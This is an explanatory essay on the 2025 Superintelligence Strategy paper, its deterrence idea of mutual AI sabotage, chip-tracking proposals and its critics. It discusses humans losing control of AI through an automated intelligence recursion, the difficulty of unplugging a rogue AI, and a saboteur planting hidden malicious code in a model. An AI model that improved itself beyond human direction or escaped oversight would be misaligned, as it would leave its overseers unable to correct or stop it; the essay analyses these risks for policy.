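# Superintelligence Strategy: the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on AI deterrence, chips and state power

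## What does the paper propose, and why?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats advanced AI as a national security problem. It deals with superintelligence, which the authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their central claim is that no great power would let a rival build such a system undisturbed. A state that races to build one can expect other states to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter it. The authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), alluding to the nuclear stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also propose keeping AI chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists, and building up national strength through AI.

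The paper came out in early March 2025 in a standard version for general readers and a longer "expert version", which Hendrycks and colleagues posted on 7 March and revised on 14 April. Hendrycks explained the timing in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said AI models trained to reason were improving quickly and the gap between the United States and China had narrowed, so a plan that relied on a large American lead no longer looked safe. He also wanted some strategy to be "lying around" when officials needed one.

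When the paper appeared, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, Schmidt was Google's former chief executive, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists them in those roles. Hendrycks was also advising Elon Musk's company xAI, and he still runs the center. Schmidt led Google from 2001 to 2011, according to Relativity Space's *Leadership* page. He took over that rocket company in the month the paper was published and, according to New Space Economy's *Eric Schmidt’s Relativity Space Gamble* (2026), was still in charge on 31 May 2026.

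Of the three authors, Wang has had the biggest change in role since co-writing this proposal to deter races to superintelligence. He joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's profile *Alexandr Wang*. He held both posts on 23 November 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported on a warning Wang had just posted about AI that improves itself.

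### The three threats

Rival states come first on the list. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that one state could use AI to win a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over all others, including nuclear powers. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that AI might, for example, make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, track down mobile missile launchers, or help design a missile defense that works. Any of these would weaken a country's ability to strike back after an attack, which is what protects it now.

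The authors also worry about rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states. An AI with an expert's knowledge of virology could help such a group make a biological weapon, and an AI hacker could attack power grids or other critical infrastructure, where Hendrycks thinks attackers have the advantage over defenders. The great powers largely share an interest in stopping rogue actors. Hendrycks does not expect them to sabotage each other over AI that is good at biology, since a superpower has little use for what he called "poor man's atom bombs" and good reason to keep them from others. Washington and Beijing could therefore cooperate against rogue actors while threatening each other's most advanced AI projects.

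The last threat is that people lose control of AI. This could happen slowly, as companies and armies hand over more and more decisions, or because somebody releases an AI agent without safeguards. But the case that matters most for the rest of the argument is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs research and design the next generation of AIs without human direction.

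In their example, the owner of an AI as good as a leading AI researcher makes 10,000 copies, each working at 100 times human pace. That is nominally the labor of a million researchers, but progress would not speed up a millionfold, because experiments take time and computing power. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, the owner would get a decade of AI progress in a year, and the people in charge would have only that year to understand and correct the changes.

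The tenfold figure is an illustration and does not come from data, but it rightly places the uncertainty in how far practical obstacles hold back the extra labor. According to Lichtenberg, Wang wrote in a November 2026 post that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of self-improvement without any constraints. Wang is well placed to see the work, and his opinion agrees with the paper's fear, but he gives no figure for the speedup.

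### Three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard leaving AI developers, chips and models unrestricted as a serious security strategy. Adversaries could buy the chips, and rogue actors could download the most capable models and use them for hacking or biological weapons. Some people oppose any restrictions because they think rules would slow American companies and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers anyway.

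A voluntary moratorium would instead halt AI development, either immediately or once tests show that a model has crossed some danger threshold. The authors object that militaries want the same abilities these tests are meant to detect, such as hacking. A treaty would not solve this without a way to verify it, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

Hendrycks has since moved toward a pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that in November 2026 he called for an indefinite halt to the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. This need not contradict the paper, which rejects a *voluntary* halt, because Hendrycks now seems to want politicians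 to impose one. But the worry about secret work abroad also applies to a compulsory American pause, unless something restrains China too.

The third strategy is a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a program of this kind in 2024. In the version the authors criticize, the government gathers chips and leading researchers at one site and tries to build superintelligence first, so that the United States can dictate terms. The authors argue that the project could not stay secret. Satellites would spot the data center, and, as Hendrycks remarked in the interview, people would notice if several hundred top researchers were suddenly missing. The authors think China would move to stop the project because it would see an attempt at permanent American dominance, or an accident in the making that could kill its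 own people too.

They instead propose a "Multipolar Strategy" with three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The last two are more familiar. For nonproliferation, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, while developers would build in safeguards against malicious use and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. For competitiveness, governments would use AI in the armed forces and expand chip manufacturing at home in case China invades Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. They would also set legal rules for AI agents and adopt policies to soften the effects of automation on workers.

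### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The deterrence part takes the objection to the Manhattan Project and turns it into a general rule. If China would stop an American bid for dominance, the United States would stop a Chinese one for the same reasons. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, it endangers every state. Its rivals have reason to fear the project in both cases.
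2. A project of this kind needs very large data centers, a great deal of electricity and many specialists. Rivals can see it, and they can damage it.
3. States that have both the motive and the means will threaten to sabotage the project, and will carry out the threat if they must.
4. A state that foresees this cannot count on finishing, so it does not dare to race.

Premise 1 is clever because it holds whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. An official in Beijing who is sure American engineers can control it has reason to stop them, and so does one who thinks they will fail. But the premise does require that superintelligence would be decisive. Hendrycks replied in the interview that people who doubt this are themselves betting that more intelligence would bring no further breakthroughs that upset the military balance. He did not expect governments to accept that bet.

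*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in Time for general readers, applies the reasoning to both the United States and its rivals. If China came close to AI that could improve itself, the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might likewise threaten American ones if the United States came close.

Premise 3 holds only if leaders believe that superintelligence is near enough to worry about, and the authors' statements on this point do not quite agree. The paper's abstract presents MAIM as a description of the position that the AI superpowers are already in. In the Time essay, it is a regime that they expect to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks was even more cautious in the interview, where he said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not claim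 that China was discussing anything like it. The cautious version is more believable, because a government that has never considered sabotaging a rival's AI project deters nobody, even if the sabotage would be easy.

The name refers to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side gains by attacking because the victim's surviving missiles would still destroy the attacker. This stalemate came about only after the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted about four years until the Soviet Union built its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the pursuit of an AI monopoly to give way to deterrence similarly.

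They liken MAIM to MAD because both work only as long as each side can hurt the other. A good defense can therefore be dangerous, since a state that felt safe might be tempted to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defenses against missiles. Beyond this shared vulnerability, the comparison is loose. Hendrycks told his interviewer that he used the acronym largely "to allude to" MAD, and he also compared MAIM to the way great powers refrain from destroying each other's power grids. MAIM's sabotage would also target the AI project itself before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and falls on a whole society. Much of the criticism of the paper concerns whether deterrence can still work given these differences.

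Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs, which are increasingly severe actions a state could take against a rival. What a state would do to a rival's AI project depends on how far up the ladder it is willing to go.

Espionage is at the bottom, since a government has to know what a rival is building before it can object. Hendrycks thought in 2025 that China had little spying left to do, and called the United States "basically an open book" in AI. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with the work so that the finished AI performs worse than its makers expected. The makers may never discover the sabotage, which lowers the risk of retaliation, but sabotage that goes unnoticed doesn't deter anyone.

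One rung higher, a state launches a cyberattack on a data center or its power supply and no longer tries to hide the damage. If this fails, it may consider physical strikes on data centers. The authors think states will probably not need them, and Hendrycks has called them "pretty needless". The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs the existing escalation ladders between nuclear powers. The authors use the term "maiming attack" for any sabotage of a rival's AI project, whether covert or military.

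The argument depends mostly on the middle rungs. A threat to bomb a data center inside a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because it could start a war in which the attacker would lose far more than it could hope to gain. A threat to disable one by cyberattack is easier to believe, and it would be enough if data centers are as fragile as premise 2 assumes.

### How the standoff would stay stable, and how it would end

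States that threaten each other in this way could start a war by accident, and "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to prevent it. One is for the great powers to make their escalation ladders clear in advance. A rival would then know which projects cross a red line, the threshold that provokes a response, and would be less likely to mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general attack.

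The paper proposes building data centers far from cities. Hendrycks pointed out that disabling the power plant beside a data center would do much more harm if the plant also supplied a city. He took the idea from nuclear planning, where strategists came to prefer aiming missiles at military bases instead of cities. He said MAIM should not become "mutually assured human destruction".

More strangely, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states not protect their AI projects so well that rivals can no longer spy on them or strike them. As with the missile treaty, the reasoning is that a state with an invulnerable project could race without fear. They also doubt that such protection would work. Burying a giant data center would be very expensive and add years of construction, rivals could sabotage it while it was being built, and concrete wouldn't stop insiders or hackers. Hendrycks made the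 same case about secrecy. He said American companies would need many years to build security strong enough to keep out a superpower, and would lose much of their workforce because a large share of their top researchers are Chinese nationals.

This is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, which asks the same companies to guard their model weights like classified intelligence. To satisfy both demands, a laboratory would need defenses that stop a terrorist group but still let a foreign intelligence service see some of what it is doing. Hendrycks's statements suggest this middle level of security, but he did not explain how a company could maintain it when every improvement against criminals also hinders spies.

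Inspections would be a more orderly way to see inside a rival's project. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, in which countries gave up some secrecy for stability by letting each other fly over their territory. The authors also suggest off-switches under joint control, so that rivals could halt a dangerous project without attacking it. Both measures require much more trust than espionage does. The United States and China seem more likely to negotiate them once the standoff exists than to use them to bring it about.

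Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect the standoff to last forever or want to rule out superintelligence for good. In their conclusion, they look forward to a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states, with an agreement to share the benefits. These conditions address the fears in premise 1. A slow pace gives people time to notice that they are losing control, and shared supervision and benefits give rivals less reason to fear domination. Hendrycks placed this "much later on". Until then, MAIM is supposed to gain time. In effect, it would use the threat of sabotage to enforce the moratorium that they thought impossible on a voluntary basis.

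The expert version's list of frequently asked questions includes whether the authors are recommending that states attack each other's data centers, and the answer begins with "No". They present MAIM as a dynamic that follows from the interests of states, whether or not anybody likes it. Other statements from the same circle are harder to read as pure description. The Time essay calls on the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation", and to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* that the paper "is not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". None of the three authors has urged an attack on any existing facility, so the denial holds in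 that sense, but they do want Washington to threaten retaliation and build the means to carry it out.

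## Would the threat of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

The threat of sabotage might slow a race to superintelligence, but the paper's critics give good reasons to doubt that it would stop one. The policy research organization RAND published a critique on 13 March 2025, days after the paper came out, and others followed over the next few months. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the main objections that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

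### Unclear red lines

AI improves gradually, so rivals get no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem". If American AI gets a little better every month, China never reaches an obvious moment to sabotage it.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, makes the same point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He also thinks that *Superintelligence Strategy*'s main candidate for a red line, the intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, is about the last point at which a rival could react. An earlier line would be hard to draw too, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research, and its developers often can't predict by how much. They can extend its abilities after training, so a test during development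 may miss what the finished system can do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, because under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly what "sufficiently" means, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to make a red line clear, the first small act of sabotage can make it clear.

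This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but vagueness is much more dangerous under MAIM than in the grid example. The victim of a blackout can take its time working out what happened before it responds. A state that wants to stop a recursion has to act before the recursion finishes, based on an estimate of how far the research has got.

Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how difficult the estimate would be. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work, so this was not yet a recursion, but it is the kind of rise the critics had in mind. Under the paper's definition, Beijing had no reason to object at 26%, and it would have little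 guidance on whether to object at 60% or 95%.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A foreign government would have to steal that evidence or guess at it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

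There is no public sign that China or Russia responded by threatening anyone's data centers. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but he asked for an international agreement on human control and made no threats. Covert sabotage might have gone unnoticed, and a doubling of pace may not cross anyone's red line. Still, the work moved a long way toward the paper's red line, and no rival publicly said at what point it would intervene, although MAIM relies on such signals.

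### Seeing a rival's progress

Even a clear line can deter rivals only if they can tell when someone crosses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why this is difficult. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave fewer traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for an intelligence service to confirm it. There are many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites, are developing advanced models.

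Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the opposite case, analysts overlook a new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first. Each side knows that the other might strike on bad information, which gives both a reason to strike early. Spying may make this worse, since an agent who can monitor a project can usually also steal from it.

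Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept these dangers but blame them on the race. They argue that rivals with poor information would fear each other even if no one had written about MAIM, and that states with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war. They propose more openness through talks, inspections and technical checks on what data centers are doing, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept these measures.

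Abecassis had already pointed out that this is circular. A state needs to see a rival's project before it can credibly threaten to punish a violation, but it is supposed to gain that view by making the threat. He thinks the only way out might be to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks much more like blackmail. The problem is not completely circular, because ordinary espionage already gives states some view of each other, though probably not an equal one. Arnold expects China to find spying easier, because American laboratories have lax security and China controls its own society much more tightly. Deterrence would then restrain the United States more than China, giving the United States little reason to maintain it.

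### Sabotage that fails or backfires

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's critique of the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Mazarr later restated their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. The three also feared that mutual suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

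Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject RAND's description of the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They think those words describe the state bidding for total dominance, and that a rival that sabotages the bid is defending itself.

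Norms can change, but both sides rely on the same American nuclear threat. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as evidence that a vague threat can deter cyberattacks, while Wildeford and Delaney cite it as a reason China might not dare to carry one out. If the threat has kept rivals from attacking the American grid, it should also make them wary of attacking American data centers. China could still try a smaller, deniable operation, but small operations are the least likely to stop a project.

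Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on many kinds of hardware run by different operators, who could switch machines off once they noticed. Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises in which players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither had to stop in any of the games he had seen. He concedes that this is a limited sample, and players in a game don't know what a real cyber command can do.

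### How easily can an attacker disable a data center?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is unusually exposed. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to put underground because they are large and give off a lot of heat. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that tried to protect all of this might fall behind in the race.

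The 2026 Iran war supports their claim that ordinary data centers are fragile. In March, Iranian drones hit facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the strikes effectively took the company's Bahrain region offline and left the data in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates unrecoverable. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the damaged sites were still out of service. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

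So drones can put a commercial data center out of action for at least half a year. The strikes are weaker evidence about whether China would attack one in the United States, because Iran was already at war and struck sites in small neighboring countries that have no nuclear weapons. Amazon was able to restore customers' data in the Emirates, except for what they kept only in the damaged zone. An AI developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere would lose chips and time but keep the model.

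A saboteur could also try cutting the electricity, which might seem gentler. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concluded that American authorities could not count on stopping an out-of-control AI this way. Much of the difficulty is legal, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains, and would not deter a foreign saboteur. But the saboteur would face the same backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The saboteur would therefore have to disable the backup supply too, or keep the grid connection down until the backup ran out.

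Colgan and colleagues also note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the places that could have produced it. Before anyone has trained a model that can automate AI research, a saboteur has a few enormous targets. Afterwards, copies of the model could work in many more places, although a recursion with thousands of them would still need a great deal of hardware. The best time to attack is therefore before the recursion starts, but at that point the rival has not yet crossed MAIM's proposed red line. The authors and their critics mostly miss this problem in their exchange.

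### What a racing state stands to lose

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state even if sabotage would work, because a state that gives up its project loses it anyway. If the worst a rival can do is take the project away, the state may as well try.

A simple sum shows how much this matters. Let success be worth V, let a sabotaged project cost C, and let p be the probability that sabotage succeeds. Count giving up as zero. Racing then pays on average if

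(1 − p)V − pC > 0, which means p < V / (V + C).

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth V = 100 and failing means a loss of C = 10. Racing is then worthwhile as long as sabotage is less than about 91% likely to succeed. If C rises to 100, the threshold falls to 50%. A state can therefore deter a race either by making sabotage nearly certain to work or by making the loss from failure much larger.

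The evidence on data centers doesn't suggest a success rate above 90%, so a would-be saboteur has to rely on raising C. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the other side regret the action even if it succeeds. Destroying an AI project is denial. To raise C from 10 to 100, a state would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is punishment and carries a much higher risk of war.

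The calculation omits several things that could change the result, including the risk that the winner loses control of its own superintelligence. If the chance of this is 30% and the harm would be 200, completing the project is worth only 10 on average (70 − 60). With C = 10, the threshold drops from 91% to 50%. If the chance of losing control is above one third, racing has a negative expected value even when nobody threatens sabotage. Persuading leaders that they might lose control could therefore do as much to prevent a race as a large arsenal of cyberweapons.

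A state that gives up may also lose something, because a rival might secretly continue and win. If the state puts its expected loss from this at 10, then with the original values it should race unless sabotage is certain to succeed. A threat works much better when the side making it gives some assurance that it will hold back as well. Leaders may also be more cautious than the calculation assumes. Abecassis thinks a high chance of losing a huge investment or provoking a war could deter a government even when the average result favors racing, although fear of a rival could have the opposite effect.

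Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might choose less dangerous methods if other states reserved their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion. If it ignored all warnings and hardened its facilities, everyone would know what it intended, and others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not believe that a state expecting this treatment would race whatever the consequences.

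Those benefits are real, but this claim is weaker than the original one, that states would not dare to race. Stopping a rival that persists would also depend mostly on the "sober next steps", which sound like the dangerous punishment that Abecassis warns of. The RAND paper adds that if a state could use superintelligence to block an attack, being close to building it would be a reason to hurry.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

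Many critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make mutual assured destruction work, and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM:

- Everybody can recognize the act that calls for a response.
- The victim can see an attack coming in time.
- The victim knows who launched it.
- The victim's own weapons survive.
- Retaliation with those weapons would almost certainly succeed.
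- Neither side is likely to lose control of its weapons.
- Both sides understand all of this.

Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A state that acts preemptively doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't need to be identified. A government that expects someone to wreck its project has reason not to start, even if it would never find out who did it.

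That answers the points about attribution and surviving weapons, but it makes the points about recognition, warning and success more pressing, because a preemptor must get it right with incomplete information. The Iranian comparison isn't very reassuring either. Hendrycks and Khoja called the American effort "ongoing", and a state that has to keep attacking a program has not deterred it. The United States could also act against Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation, but neither Washington nor Beijing could assume that about the other.

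Mazarr argues, more fundamentally, that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM "inverts" this by making the first strike the normal way to keep order. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that they never claimed the two systems were identical. But if they give up the comparison, they can no longer use the record of nuclear deterrence as a reason for confidence in MAIM, which has no record of its own.

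### How likely is it to work?

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney reviews the debate and reduces the argument to three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

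The percentages are one researcher's judgment, not based on data. They are useful mainly for showing how quickly a conclusion becomes doubtful when it depends on several steps that are each fairly likely. Delaney estimates the chance of a delay of six months or more, so the chance of delaying superintelligence for years should be lower.

His review makes some points that are missing from the main exchanges. China might steal American models instead of sabotaging them, and feel no need to attack as long as it could keep up, though its shortage of computing power might prevent that. Influential people in China are also more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could be caught unprepared. A saboteur might also succeed without destroying anything, by planting hidden malicious code in an American model or merely claiming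 to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to trust the model with military work. This last idea is one of the better arguments for MAIM, since a false claim is easy to make and carries less risk of war than a missile.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr would replace MAIM with a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and other harm from AI. Although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise against hardening AI facilities, Mazarr would have the United States hide, disperse and harden its own so that nobody could hope to disable them in a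 first strike.

The disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps over a long period, with AI advancing much faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, promises and preparation are safer than threats. Anthropic's 2026 figures don't settle this, but faster AI research makes it riskier to plan only for a slow transition. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and a rival could easily see hardened data centers as preparation to race.

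*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is meant to depend less on any forecast. Karl Mueller also co-wrote RAND's original critique. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to be able to survive whatever happens and keep its options open, without having to find a red line or start a fight over one. The plan would not help much if another country lost control of a superintelligence, since no one can be sure of surviving that. The case for stopping a project in advance is strongest for this risk.

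Abecassis would keep deterrence but have states intervene much earlier. They would watch the production of advanced chips, or the buildup of chips in large data centers, and act before anyone could train a dangerous model. Factories and large data centers are easier to see than progress in software, and a state could intervene while there were still few targets. However, everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the plan would work only if governments could track the chips.

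## Can AI chips be controlled as enriched uranium is?

AI chips can only partly be controlled as enriched uranium is. Governments can probably track chips well enough to slow a company that needs tens of thousands of them, but they have little hope of denying a terrorist group the few it would need to run a model that somebody else has trained. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because rogue actors are the main target of their nonproliferation plan. They reason that terrorists are less predictable than superpowers, so states can't rely on threats to deter them and have to limit their capabilities.

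Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call security against a superpower's spies implausible, so their plan doesn't try to keep everything from China. They want companies to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them out of conviction. They think a public release could be far worse than theft by China, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Tracking the chips

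Superintelligence Strategy aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would first apply for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The license would name the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move.

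Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the records. Tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would monitor the sites between visits, and satellite images would help find undeclared data centers. If an owner said a chip was broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal so that it couldn't be secretly resold.

Superintelligence Strategy also proposes changing chips' firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. A chip could report its location. It could need a fresh cryptographic authorization at regular intervals and stop working without one, much like a stolen iPhone that its owner has disabled. The firmware could also block connections to chips outside an approved list, which would make a secret cluster harder to build, or block the training of models without permission. Nobody can build controls like these into uranium.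 Hendrycks and colleagues expect the controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to be perfect.

### What a location check can prove

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply after t milliseconds means that the distance d is at most

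d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

A reply within 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km of the server, and a reply within 10 ms puts it within 1,000 km. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network congested. An owner can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Whether this is good enough depends on the border. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 ms can't be in Hong Kong, although it could be in Malaysia. But a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within 10 ms could be in the Chinese city of Nanning, some 320 km away. Ruling out Nanning requires a reply within about 3 ms, including delays in the network and the chip. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging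 Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a reply in a third of a millisecond.

The check only locates the chip's secret key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. An offline chip doesn't reply at all, so there has to be a penalty for not replying, such as losing the next authorization. The check also can't show who is using the chip. A chip in a Malaysian data center can pass every test while it trains a model for a company in Beijing.

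Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, is introducing part of this system. On 30 November 2026, it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But it can't switch a chip off remotely, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026).

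Nvidia also wants neoclouds to hand over their customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Those lists may matter more than the location data because they could help identify who is using the chips.

### How far the uranium comparison holds

Chips, like enriched uranium, are physical goods that are very hard to make, and only a few companies can produce the best chips. Officials can count chips at a border, but not algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues add that compute largely determines what an AI can do, as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks.

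They cite two studies from 2024 for this figure. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, examined whether benchmarks meant to measure safety track general ability and compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, modeled families of language models as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Both studies compared existing models, and they are good evidence that developers who use more compute get better results. But a correlation doesn't establish the minimum compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, and a limit meant to stop terrorists depends on that minimum.

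The minimum also falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 310 in five years (10,000 / 2⁵). The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on physics and doesn't shrink like this. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. This is the company's own comparison, and parameters are only a rough guide to compute, but counting chips would miss this kind of gain.

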